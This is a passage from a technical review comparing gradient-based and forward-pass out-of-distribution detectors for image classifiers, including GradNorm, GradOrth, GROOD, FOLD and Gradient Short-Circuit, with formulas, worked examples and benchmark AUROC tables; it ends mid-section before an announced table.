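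where a high score means novel. The sum is 0 for a fully confident output and 0.9 for an even split between ten classes. As with the predicted-class target, the two factors pull in opposite directions.

They tested these scores on six pairs made from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and on the ImageNet benchmark Huang and colleagues had used. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Score | Needs a gradient by definition | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
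|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | No | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Energy | No | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| GradNorm's output factor alone | No | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Feature norm times energy | No | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| GradNorm | Yes | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad | Yes | 0.925 | 0.694 |

GradNorm multiplies its output factor by the feature norm, but on the small datasets the output factor alone beat GradNorm on five of the six pairs. The exception was CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where GradNorm scored 0.995 and the output factor 0.948.

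On ImageNet, the feature norm helped, but multiplying it by the energy score worked better than GradNorm on all four datasets of novel inputs. Both methods require only a single forward pass.

Igoe and colleagues got a higher ImageNet average, 0.917, by replacing the L1 norm of the features with a norm of order 0.3. They found this setting by trying many combinations on the test benchmark, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. The 0.879 result doesn't depend on that search, because it uses the same L1 norm as GradNorm.

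One of the seven gradient scores in their comparison shows how little a moderate AUROC can mean on the small datasets. It takes the average gradient under the network's own probabilities and then measures its size. That average is zero for every input:

$$\sum_k p_k \nabla \ln p_k = \nabla \sum_k p_k = \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

The score still had an average AUROC of 0.741 for the last layer and 0.725 for the whole network. It presumably measured rounding or sampling error, whose size can depend on the features and the probabilities.

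### The BatchGrad test

Igoe and colleagues also challenge the feature-extraction hypothesis directly. Fitting one image to a uniform label, they point out, doesn't require new features. Any change that flattens the output for that image is enough, even if it spoils the output for every other image. Their BatchGrad score is an attempt to close this loophole by adding one training image $x_i$ of each class, with its correct label $y_i$, to the loss:

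$$S_{\text{BatchGrad}} = \sum_k p_k \left\| \nabla_\theta \Big( \ln p_k(x) + \sum_i \ln p_{y_i}(x_i) \Big) \right\|_1 .$$

They reason that if gradients reveal missing features, the gradient of the whole network should detect novelty better than the gradient of the last layer. But the whole network averaged only 0.787, compared with 0.925 for the last layer, so they conclude that the hypothesis doesn't explain why gradient detectors work.

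The results for individual pairs make this conclusion less secure.

| Training data | Novel data | ExGrad, last layer | BatchGrad, last layer | ExGrad, all layers | BatchGrad, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 0.840 | 0.851 | 0.830 | 0.843 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.950 |
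| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.502 |

The whole-network version of BatchGrad failed only on the CIFAR-10 network. On the other four pairs, both versions had an average AUROC of about 0.93. The early layers of the CIFAR-10 network must carry some useful signal, since ExGrad worked well on the same layers. Two AUROCs so close to 0.5 may point to a problem in the calculation.

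BatchGrad also doesn't measure whether a network can fit a new image without forgetting the old ones. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and a well-trained network has almost no gradient on images it already fits. Adding such images to the loss therefore changes the gradient very little, which would explain why the last-layer results for BatchGrad and ExGrad never differ by more than 0.011. An experimenter would have to train the network for some steps or use second derivatives to test whether it can fit the new image without forgetting.

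The other comparisons between layers are better evidence. Using all layers instead of only the last one changed the average AUROC of each of the seven gradient scores by at most 0.025, and lowered it for four of them. Huang and colleagues likewise found that GradNorm worked best on the last layer. These results count against the prediction that the earlier layers hold most of the signal, at least for scores that combine all layers into one number.

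### How far the objection reaches

For last-layer norms, the objection that gradients tell no more than activations follows from algebra. GradNorm, ExGrad and the last entry in Lee and AlRegib's list of norms are each a product of features and output errors.

Igoe and colleagues' work doesn't settle whether the gradient norms from the remaining layers are useful. They describe Lee and AlRegib's method as using a uniform target, but it uses a label that marks every class as correct, which produces a different gradient. They also didn't test a detector that receives each layer's norm separately. In generative models, a few layers with large gradients can dominate the total norm and hide a useful signal in other layers, and the same could happen in classifiers.

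Their experiments also leave out autoencoders and generative models. The algebra still applies to the linear decoder, and Toll beat GradCon's published averages without using gradients. With Glow, however, the layers' gradient norms usually beat the typicality test, so the gradients added information beyond the likelihood. A stronger statistic from the forward pass might have done the same.

### What would count as extra information

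A gradient is a function of the forward-pass quantities, the target and the weights, so it contains no information about the input that isn't already in them. The practical question is whether a statistic that is easy to compute from the forward pass can detect novel inputs as well as the gradient does.

The usual statistics can miss differences in which hidden units an input activates. For example, a small network might have one output and three hidden units, with outgoing weights of 3, 5 and 1. Input A activates only the first unit, with a value of 2, so the output is 6. Input B activates the other two units, each with a value of 1, so the output is also 6. The L1 norm of the features is 2 in both cases, so any score based only on that norm and the output is the same for A and B.

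The first-layer gradient differs between A and B. The error that reaches the hidden units is 3 times the output error for A, and $\sqrt{5^2+1^2}$, or about 5.1 times, for B. If the two inputs have the same length, B's first-layer gradient is 1.7 times as large as A's.

Here a forward pass can recover the difference by adding up the squared outgoing weights of the active units, which gives 9 for A and 26 for B. In a deep network, the same calculation for an early layer has to follow each active unit's influence through all the later layers, which backpropagation does efficiently. The early gradient is therefore worth computing only if novel inputs tend to activate units with an unusual influence on the output.

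A fair test would train three detectors on the same labelled images, one using the gradient norm of each layer, another using the activation norms and output probabilities, and the third using all of these. It would then compare them on kinds of novelty absent from their training. Lee and colleagues trained their detector only on gradients, and the only unseen kinds of anomaly they tested it on were adversarial attacks. In the nearest comparison, between R2-AD2's gradients and A³'s hidden activations in autoencoders, neither was consistently better.

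### Replies since 2022

No direct replication of Igoe and colleagues' experiments appears to have been published by October 2026. The 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues doesn't mention the objection. It compares its method with GradNorm, for which it reports an AUROC of 0.594 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while Igoe and colleagues got 0.995 with a different network. Because results vary so much between networks, outperforming GradNorm on one network is weak evidence about gradients in general.

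Dauncey and colleagues cite the critique while briefly discussing classifiers, but their experiments are on generative models. They prove that the score vector doesn't depend on how the data are coded, and note that this proof doesn't carry over directly to classifiers.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network* (2024) uses the gradients of all layers but gives later layers more weight, arguing that they reveal more about what a classifier hasn't learned. Layer $l$ gets the weight $e^{\lambda l}$, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the tenth layer counts 90 times as much as the first. This agrees with the finding that the last layer works best, but fits poorly with the idea that novelty shows up throughout the network.

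Other detectors use the full gradient rather than only its norm. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) criticises earlier detectors for ignoring the gradient's direction, and compresses the whole gradient into a few principal components. *GROOD* (2023) reports smaller gradient norms for familiar inputs but uses the full gradient vector, because the gradient's direction can also differ between inputs. Igoe and colleagues didn't test such detectors, since all seven of their gradient scores, and BatchGrad, measure only the gradient's size.

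## Using the direction of the gradient as well as its size

A gradient norm discards direction, so it can't distinguish two inputs whose gradients have the same length but would change different weights. Several detectors instead compare the whole gradient with all or part of the gradients of normal inputs. Some outperform norms, but the direction of a weight gradient isn't always the reason.

### Two gradients of equal length

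Suppose a network has two weights. The gradients of normal inputs average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. Input A has the gradient (4, 0) and input B has (0, 4), so both norms are 4. Normal inputs often produce gradients like A's but almost never like B's, whose second entry is eight standard deviations from the average.

The Mahalanobis distance makes this correction for any number of weights. If $\mu$ is the mean of the normal gradients and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the squared distance of a new gradient $g$ is

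$$D^2 = (g-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(g-\mu),$$

which is 1 for A and 64 for B. Rao's score statistic has the same form, with the score vector as $g$, a mean of zero and the Fisher information matrix as $\Sigma$. It also has the same practical problem, because $\Sigma$ has an entry for every pair of weights. A detector therefore has to use a few weights, simplify the matrix or shorten the gradient first.

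### Mahalanobis distance between gradients

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient-Based Novelty Detection Boosted by Self-Supervised Binary Classification*, use the gradient from one layer of a classifier, the last layer of its feature extractor. They backpropagate the loss with the predicted class $c$ as the target, then compute

$$D^2(x) = (g_c(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(g_c(x)-\mu_c),$$

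where $\mu_c$ is the average gradient of the training images of class $c$ and all classes share $\Sigma$. A high value means novel. The method needs the labelled training set but no novel examples.

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this distance had an AUROC of 0.916 on SVHN, 0.911 on TinyImageNet and 0.860 on CIFAR-100. Sun and colleagues quote higher AUROCs of 0.991 on SVHN and 0.995 on TinyImageNet for a Mahalanobis distance between features, but that detector used some novel examples to weight its layers.

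The headline results, between 0.980 and 0.9999 on the same datasets, come from adding a second, smaller network that first classifies each image as familiar or novel. If the image is classified as novel, the detector backpropagates an unlikely class instead of the predicted one, which greatly increases the gradient and the distance. The final score therefore largely reflects the second network's classification.

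That network trains on the images with the largest and smallest distances in the unlabelled test stream, half of which is novel. It also processes images in batches that are either all familiar or all novel. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.980 with batches of 128 but 0.848 with batches of eight, which is lower than without the second network. A deployed detector can't separate familiar and novel inputs into batches in advance, so the results with the predicted class are better evidence about gradient distances.

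### GradOrth and the subspace of normal features

Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, measure how much of the last-layer gradient lies in directions typical of normal data. They collect the features of a few normal images, ten per class for ImageNet, and find the main directions that account for 97% of the features' total squared length. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $S$, the score is

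$$O(x) = \|\nabla_W L\; S S^{\top}\|,$$

where a low value means novel. In the two-weight example, if $S$ contains only the first axis, A scores 4 and B scores 0. But a gradient of (0.4, 0) would score only 0.4 despite pointing exactly along the normal axis, so the score still depends on length as well as direction.

The subspace comes from features, not gradients. This works because the last-layer gradient is the output error $e$ times the features $h$, so every row of it is a multiple of $h$. The same fact simplifies the score to

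$$O(x) = \|e\|\,\|S^{\top}h\| .$$

GradOrth's score is therefore a product of two factors, like GradNorm's, but it uses an L2 norm and removes the unusual part of the features. A forward pass provides both factors, so the objection of Igoe and colleagues applies here too. As with GradNorm, whether out-of-distribution inputs score higher or lower than familiar ones depends on the target, and using the predicted class could reverse the order.

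On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Behpour and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 18.57% for GradOrth, although their figures for the four datasets average 18.88%. In the same comparison, GradNorm averaged 40.29%, and the best rival, ASH, which prunes activations during the forward pass, averaged 22.73%. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, GradOrth averaged 33.35% and GradNorm 45.98%.

These are large gains over GradNorm, but the two scores also use different norms. GradOrth worked best with the L2 norm, and Behpour and colleagues say this is because it treats all dimensions equally. Huang and colleagues gave the same reason for preferring the L1 norm in GradNorm, so it can't explain both results. Scoring $\|e\|\,\|h\|$ on the same network would show how much the projection contributes.

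### Reducing the whole gradient

*Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* starts from the gradient of the whole network and avoids the missing label by using the energy, $E(x) = -\ln\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_w E = -\sum_k p_k \nabla_w f_k ,$$

the average gradient of the raw scores, weighted by the network's own probabilities. The method subtracts the training average from each entry, usually divides by the entry's typical size, and projects the result onto a matrix $V$. The columns of $V$ are either the main principal components of the training gradients or the average gradient of each class. An existing detector can then use the short vector in place of features.

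The projection can discard the part of the gradient that signals novelty. In the two-weight example, keeping only the first principal component would turn B's gradient into 0, the average value for normal inputs. On CIFAR-10 test images, the discarded part is 68% as long as the whole gradient when $V$ contains the ten class averages, and 8% as long when it contains 200 principal components. The values for novel images fell within the normal range in the leading dimensions, which number roughly as many as the classes, and were noticeably larger than normal only in later dimensions.

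On ImageNet, the method uses the thousand class averages and a sample of 50,000 training images. The table shows the average FPR95, in percent, of the best detector tested on each network.

| Network | Best detector on features | Best detector on reduced gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.70 | 23.03 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.11 | 43.16 |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.47 | 37.96 |
| Vision transformer | 29.17 | 23.75 |

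The ResNet-50 result depends on one dataset, the scenes from Places, where its FPR95 is 0.00%. The other three networks score between 35% and 54% there. Without Places, the ResNet-50 averages would be 29.8% for features and 30.7% for gradients. The other networks provide better evidence because their gains of 5 to 7 points don't rely on a perfect score.

The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of vector. On ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance between reduced gradients had an AUROC of 0.493, no better than chance, while the distance to a nearby training gradient reached 0.876.

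Direction may help most with new kinds of object, where norms did poorly. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour distance between reduced gradients had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.858 for Lee and colleagues' per-layer norms on the same type of network. But the nearest-neighbour distance between ordinary features, which need only a forward pass, had an AUROC of 0.905, just 0.01 lower than with gradients.

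### An artificial prototype instead of weights

*GROOD* (2025) computes a gradient with respect to a point in feature space. Each known class has a prototype, the average feature vector of its training images. An additional prototype $q$ represents novelty and is the average of synthetic features made by blending the features of normal images. A softmax over the negative distances from an input's features $h$ to all the prototypes gives the probability $\pi(h)$ that the input belongs with $q$.

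If the target is any of the known classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to $q$ is

$$\nabla_q L = \pi(h)\,\frac{h-q}{\|h-q\|} .$$

Each input has a vector whose length is the probability of novelty, $\pi$, and whose direction runs from $q$ towards the input. The anomaly score is the distance from this vector to the nearest training image's vector. Two inputs on opposite sides of $q$, each with $\pi = 0.2$, have vectors of equal length that are 0.4 apart. If only one side contains training images, the score can separate the two inputs.

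The method solves the label problem because every known class gives the same gradient. It needs labelled training images but no real novel images. The paper reports better results than established detectors, particularly on ImageNet. An idealised prototype improved detection significantly, so the position of $q$ matters. The formula uses only features and needs no backpropagation, so these results aren't evidence about weight gradients.

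### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian statistics gives a reason to scale a gradient by the curvature of the loss. A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over possible weights, and its prediction for an input is uncertain if plausible weights give different outputs. The Laplace approximation replaces that distribution with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The training data constrain the weights most tightly in directions where the loss curves steeply.

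Let $g$ be the gradient of one output with respect to the weights. A small weight change $\delta$ moves the output by about $g^{\top}\delta$, so the variance of the output is, up to a constant factor,

$$g^{\top}H^{-1}g .$$

If the curvature is the same number $a$ in every direction, the formula becomes $\|g\|^2/a$, which ranks inputs the same way as the norm of $g$. If the Fisher information matrix replaces $H$, the formula measures sensitivity in the Fisher–Rao metric, which defines the size of a weight change by how much it changes the model's distribution. The formula then gives the square of the largest output change per unit of that size.

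However, $g$ is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. A loss gradient contains the output error as a factor, so it is zero when the error is zero, while the output gradient lacks this factor and can still be nonzero. The table shows this difference for the linear autoencoder without biases. Both gradient columns sum the results for the two output entries. The last column uses an estimate of $H$ from the output gradients of the four training points and leaves out the one direction of weight change that affects no output.

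| Input | Reconstruction error | Norm of loss gradient | Squared norm of output gradients | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), training | 0.5 | 3 | 28 | 3 |
| (0, 5) | 12.5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| (10, 0.5) | 0.125 | 5 | 300 | 22.5 |
| (100, 0) | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 2,222 |

Only the variance ranks all three new inputs above the training point. The plain norm of the output gradients does not rank (0, 5) above it. That input's gradient lies entirely along the second encoder weight, where the curvature is only 1, compared with 9 and 18 in the other directions. The variance corrects for this by dividing by the curvature.

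The variance still doesn't distinguish a novel input from a familiar one made brighter. It is also hard to compute for a real network, because $H$ has as many entries as the full Fisher information matrix.

### Curvature at the new input

Park, Jung and colleagues argue in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (June 2026) that Laplace methods assume a flatter loss for normal inputs than for novel ones. They tested this assumption by measuring the curvature of the loss on each kind of data. For a CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvature in any direction averaged 203 on normal images, 1,228 on near-OOD images and 3,417 on far-OOD images. The gap was much smaller for ImageNet, where the figures were 702, 1,171 and 1,972.

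This supports curvature as a novelty signal but doesn't directly test the Laplace formula, in which $H$ comes from the training data and stays fixed, so a new input affects only $g$. The two are still related, because much of an input's own curvature comes from its output gradients. Adding up that curvature over all directions gives roughly a weighted sum of those gradients' squared norms, which ignores direction, as the gradient norm does.

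The detector that Park and colleagues propose, FOLD, avoids the weights altogether and uses the curvature of the energy with respect to the features. If $w_k$ holds the last layer's weights for class $k$, the total curvature works out as

$$\sum_k p_k\,\|w_k-\bar w\|^2, \qquad \bar w = \sum_k p_k w_k ,$$

and a high value means novel. A network that hesitates between two classes with similar weights, such as two breeds of dog, gets a lower score than one that hesitates between a dog and a truck. Entropy would treat the two cases alike. FOLD needs only a forward pass.

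Before computing the probabilities, FOLD divides the features by their length raised to a power $\alpha$. Removing the length completely ($\alpha = 1$) raised the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.925 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.878 to 0.622 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues found the same difference between datasets with GradNorm's feature norm.

With fixed values of $\alpha$, FOLD averaged 0.872 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.863 for ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. A version of FOLD that chooses $\alpha$ from normal images alone averaged 0.862, so it no longer outperformed ReAct.

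### Size or angle

GradCon, a detector by Kwon and colleagues, scores an input by the angle between its gradient and the average training gradient. Dauncey and colleagues argue for using the gradient's size instead. They reason that near a minimum the loss is almost flat for a normal input, so the direction of its gradient varies widely. They add that the score vectors of a model's own samples average exactly zero, which leaves no average direction to compare with and makes the angle of a normal gradient mostly noise.

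GradCon's extra training term is meant to make the gradients from normal data point the same way. At the minimum of the reconstruction error, those gradients add up to zero, so they can't all align. The term can therefore work only by keeping the network away from that minimum. This means Dauncey and colleagues' argument applies to ordinary training but doesn't refute GradCon.

Direction can still be useful in an ordinary network when the normal gradients average zero. In the two-weight example, they average zero, but most lie close to the first axis, pointing one way or the other. The cosine with the average is undefined, but the Mahalanobis distance easily separates A from B. The objection therefore applies to detectors that use a single reference direction, but not to those that learn how normal gradients spread.

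Some indirect evidence suggests that direction matters in generative models. Dauncey and colleagues mention that Nalisnick and colleagues tried two statistical tests for comparing sets of samples, and that both worked only when they compared samples by the inner product of their gradients. That product depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them, so the result doesn't settle whether direction matters. For classifiers, *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that images of the same class have gradients with similar directions. But those are gradients of the energy, and ordinary training doesn't drive their average towards zero, so the argument about minima doesn't apply to them.

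The published GradCon comparison can't settle this question either, because it never scores the same network by both the size and the angle of its gradients. A better experiment would train the same autoencoder with and without the alignment term, using several random seeds. It would score both versions by the norm of each layer's gradient, by the cosine similarity to the average gradient on normal data, and by a Mahalanobis distance in a lower-dimensional gradient space. The forward-pass baseline would be reconstruction error combined with code length.

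If Dauncey and colleagues are right, the cosine should perform near chance in the ordinary network, and worse than the norm. If the alignment term works as Kwon and colleagues intend, adding it should sharply improve the cosine, which should then beat the norm within the same network. If a Mahalanobis distance beats both the norm and the baseline in the ordinary network, that would show that direction is useful even without special training.

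## Rankings on shared benchmarks and the cost of a backward pass

Independent evaluators who run many detectors under one protocol usually include only one weight-gradient norm, GradNorm. It does badly on CIFAR-10 and moderately well on ImageNet, and newer training recipes rarely improve it. GradNorm uses only last-layer gradients, so its score can be computed from a forward pass alone. These rankings therefore don't show how well gradients from the rest of the network would do, or whether their performance would justify the much greater computation they require.

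### GradNorm in OpenOOD

*OpenOOD* brought more than 30 methods into one codebase, but its results came from a single training run. *OpenOOD v1.5* trains a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet and averages the results, but it uses one pretrained ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet. It tunes detectors on separate validation images, whose novel classes don't appear in the test sets.

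The table shows AUROCs for near-OOD images first, then for far-OOD images. KNN scores an image by the distance between its features and those of a nearby training image.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
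| KNN | 0.906 / 0.930 | – / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | – / 0.806 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
| GradNorm | 0.549 / 0.576 | 0.701 / 0.691 | 0.728 / 0.843 | 0.730 / 0.903 |

On CIFAR-10, GradNorm is little better than chance. It ranks 19th for near-OOD images among the 20 detectors that work on an already trained classifier. On ImageNet, it ranks 13th of 19 for near-OOD images and sixth for far-OOD images. In the far-OOD test it beats the top softmax probability and the energy score, as Huang and colleagues also found on ImageNet, although its lead over energy is less than 0.01. Of these detectors, ASH ranks first on ImageNet in both categories. ASH's near-OOD AUROC rises to 0.822, the best in the paper, when the network is trained with AugMix, which distorts the training images in varied ways.

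The CIFAR-10 result contradicts the strong results that Huang and colleagues and Igoe and colleagues reported, but it is close to the 0.594 that Lee and colleagues got against SVHN. Random variation between training runs affects GradNorm more than most other scores (a standard deviation of 0.032 for far-OOD images, compared with 0.004 for the top softmax probability), but it probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The choice of network and training recipe is a more likely cause.

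GradNorm compares better with the softmax baseline in a harder ImageNet test, where the normal images include corrupted photographs, drawings and other restyled pictures of the known classes. GradNorm's AUROC falls to 0.627 for near-OOD images and 0.835 for far-OOD images. The AUROC of the baseline, which uses the top softmax probability, falls further, to 0.608 and 0.723. An engineer who expects image quality to change could therefore prefer GradNorm, even though it ranks below the baseline for near-OOD images in the standard test.

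### Feature norms and the number of classes

GradNorm multiplies the L1 norm of the features by an output factor. When only the predicted class has a probability above $1/C$, the score simplifies to

$$S = 2\,\|h\|_1\left(p_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{C}\right).$$

The output factor then ranks images exactly as the top softmax probability does, so only the feature norm can make GradNorm rank them differently. Suppose a ten-class network gives a familiar image a feature norm of 10 and a top probability of 0.99, and a novel image a feature norm of 14 and a top probability of 0.80. The top probability correctly ranks the familiar image as more normal. GradNorm reverses the order, with scores of 17.8 for the familiar image and 19.6 for the novel one.

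This calculation and the AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.576 suggest that the feature norm makes GradNorm perform poorly on CIFAR-10. Two earlier findings support this. Igoe and colleagues found that the output factor alone usually beat GradNorm on small datasets, and Park and colleagues found that removing the feature norm helped their own detector on CIFAR-10 but hurt it on ImageNet-200. It is less clear why novel images have relatively large feature norms in some small networks.

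The number of classes may partly explain why GradNorm's performance relative to the top softmax probability varies. For far-OOD images, GradNorm's AUROC is 0.332 lower with 10 classes, 0.086 lower with 100 and 0.059 lower with 200, but 0.050 higher with 1,000. However, the images, networks and training also differ across these benchmarks.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 give the closest comparison, because *OpenOOD v1.5* uses the same architecture, training recipe and far-OOD datasets for both. Moving from 10 to 100 classes raises GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC by 0.116 and lowers that of the top softmax probability by 0.130. But CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, and the network's accuracy falls from 95% to 77%. To isolate the effect of class count, an experimenter could train one architecture on different numbers of ImageNet classes with the same number of images per class.

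### Near-OOD images that activate familiar features

A photograph of a dog breed that ImageNet lacks will probably activate the network's dog features strongly, so its feature norm will be normal. The network may then divide its probability among several known breeds. An even split between ten of them lowers the top probability to 0.1, which clearly suggests an unfamiliar input, but it hardly changes GradNorm's output factor. In that case, both of GradNorm's factors are close to their usual values for a known breed.

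This could explain why GradNorm does better than the top softmax probability on ImageNet's far-OOD images but worse on the near-OOD ones. It is a conjecture, because the benchmark reports neither the feature norms nor the spread of the probabilities. For ImageNet, the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results also comes partly from the grouping, because *OpenOOD v1.5* assigns datasets to the two groups by how hard they are for detectors. On CIFAR-100, where it groups datasets by content, GradNorm does slightly better on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones.

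There is some evidence that the rest of the network responds to near-OOD images. Park and colleagues measured the total curvature of the loss over all weights, which is roughly related to the squared size of the output gradients. On CIFAR-100, it averaged about 10,600 for normal images, 25,400 for near-OOD images and 26,000 for far-OOD images, so the near-OOD images stood out almost as much as the far-OOD ones. On ImageNet, the averages were about 26,800, 46,500 and 61,300, so the near-OOD images stood out less. These dataset averages can hide a lot of overlap between individual images, but they suggest that GradNorm's near-OOD results may not carry over to scores that use the whole network.

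### Fifty-six training recipes

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how much a detector's performance depends on how its network was trained in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The eight novel datasets ranged from near-OOD photographs to MNIST digits and artificial images that imitate sensor failures. Because the architecture and training data stayed fixed, differences between networks reflect the recipes, apart from the chance variation of a single training run.

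Krumpl and colleagues count GradNorm among the weaker detectors, but found that its results were best, or nearly best, on the network trained with the original ResNet recipe. That network's accuracy of 76.19% is almost the same as the 76.18% of the ResNet-50 in *OpenOOD v1.5*, so the ImageNet figures in the first table are probably close to the best GradNorm can do with this architecture.

The match between detector and recipe explained 21% of the variation in AUROC across the whole study, far more than the choice of detector or recipe alone. The type of novel data explained 34%. Excluding the near-OOD images, on which all the detectors performed poorly, raised the match's share to 33%. The ranking of detectors on one network can therefore change considerably on another.

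Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better detection either. Averaged over all detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe and then fell slightly. Krumpl and colleagues found that the more aggressive recipes compressed the features, left fewer of them active and narrowed the range of the highest raw scores, so familiar and novel images overlapped more. Some of these recipes use MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, or CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another.

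They measured these changes but did not test whether the changes caused GradNorm's decline. The link is plausible because GradNorm multiplies by the sum of the feature values, so a recipe that compresses the features removes some of the differences the score relies on. A direct test would compare the feature norm and the output factor separately under each recipe.

*OpenOOD v1.5* also shows that a training recipe can hurt one detector while helping another. In the ImageNet test with altered normal images, PixMix, which mixes training photographs with patterned pictures, lowered GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC from 0.835 to 0.700 but raised that of the top softmax probability from 0.723 to 0.735. AugMix, however, raised GradNorm's near-OOD AUROC from 0.627 to 0.671.

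GradNorm's low rank may be partly due to tuning. Krumpl and colleagues tuned several rivals, including ASH, on validation sets that contained novel images, while GradNorm had no settings to tune. Implementation also affects rank. GRAM, which compares the correlations between features in many layers with their normal ranges, was near the bottom in *OpenOOD v1.5*. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, it came second on average, behind SCALE, which rescales activations. They used a version of GRAM that follows the original method more closely, including its use of intermediate layers.

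GRAM uses information from many layers but needs only a forward pass. Its AUROC was 0.897 whether or not the network had classified the familiar images correctly, while the AUROC of the top softmax probability fell from 0.907 on correctly classified images to 0.677 on misclassified ones. Proposals for whole-network gradient scores should therefore include GRAM as a baseline, along with last-layer scores.

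### Convolutional networks and transformers

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 detectors on a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. It uses five random seeds and four training datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It divides the novel datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space.

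For each training dataset and group, the paper uses statistical tests to identify the detectors that are indistinguishable from the best one. GradNorm is not among those the paper names for VGG-13. For the transformer, it is among them only once, for far-OOD images with TinyImageNet as the training data. TinyImageNet has more classes than the other three datasets, so this fits the pattern in the first table, but one result is weak support.

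GradNorm improved when it used only the part of the transformer's features that lies in the main directions of the predicted class's training images. It did better in 25 of 32 comparisons and joined four winning sets instead of one. GradOrth, which also discards the unusual part of the features, beat GradNorm in the GradOrth paper. Both results suggest that the plain feature norm is too crude because it counts familiar and unfamiliar directions equally.

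The paper relates its rankings to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to cluster each class's features tightly around their average and align those averages with the last layer's weights. The measured mismatch between the averages and the weights ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. According to the paper, weaker collapse favours gradient-based scores and scores based on reconstructing the features. Across models, the correlation between these geometric measurements and the detector rankings ranged from 0.37 to 0.70.

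That correlation isn't evidence of a cause, and it covers all the detectors together. The case for GradNorm in particular rests on the very few sets where it won. After fitting on VGG-13, the same measurements helped choose detectors for a ResNet-18, but on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers they did no better than a random shortlist of the same size.

Architectures may also differ because of the layer just before the classifier. In a standard vision transformer, this layer normalises the features, which keeps their Euclidean length nearly constant apart from a learned rescaling. In a ResNet, the features are averages of ReLU outputs, and their size can vary freely. GradNorm's feature factor should therefore carry less information in a transformer. This explanation is also untested, because none of these comparisons reports the two factors separately for transformers.

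*OpenOOD v1.5* found that transformers classified ImageNet images more accurately than the ResNet-50 but were not clearly better at detecting out-of-distribution images. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, performed much worse on transformers.

### Gradient Short-Circuit

*Gradient Short-Circuit* uses a gradient to change the features instead of measuring the gradient's size. It assumes that false confidence often depends on a few features, whereas the evidence for a familiar image is spread over many. The method has four steps:

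1. Run the image through the network, keep the features $F$ from a late layer, and find the predicted class $c$.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's raw score $y_c$ with respect to $F$.
3. Set the 5% of features with the largest absolute gradients to zero, which changes the features by $\Delta F$.
4. Estimate the new raw scores and compute their energy score, where a low value means novel.

For example, suppose the predicted class has weights (0.5, 2, 0.5). A familiar image with features (8, 2, 8) and a novel image with features (0, 6, 0) both have a raw score of 12. The second feature has the largest gradient. Setting it to zero lowers the familiar image's score to 8 and the novel image's score to 0.

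To avoid running the later layers a second time, the method uses a first-order approximation,

$$y' \approx y + J\,\Delta F,$$

where $J$ contains the derivative of every raw score with respect to every feature. If only the final linear layer follows $F$, the approximation is exact. The gradient in the second step is then just the predicted class's weights, so the method needs no backward pass at all.

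If non-linear layers follow $F$, it is doubtful that the shortcut saves computation. The paper describes it as reusing gradients from the backward pass. A backward pass from the predicted class gives only one row of $J$, but the energy score needs the new raw scores of all the classes. Computing $J\,\Delta F$ directly takes at least about as much work as the second forward pass the shortcut is meant to avoid.

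The next table shows averages over six novel datasets and five runs with a DenseNet-101. ConjNorm, which models the density of the features, is the best competing method.

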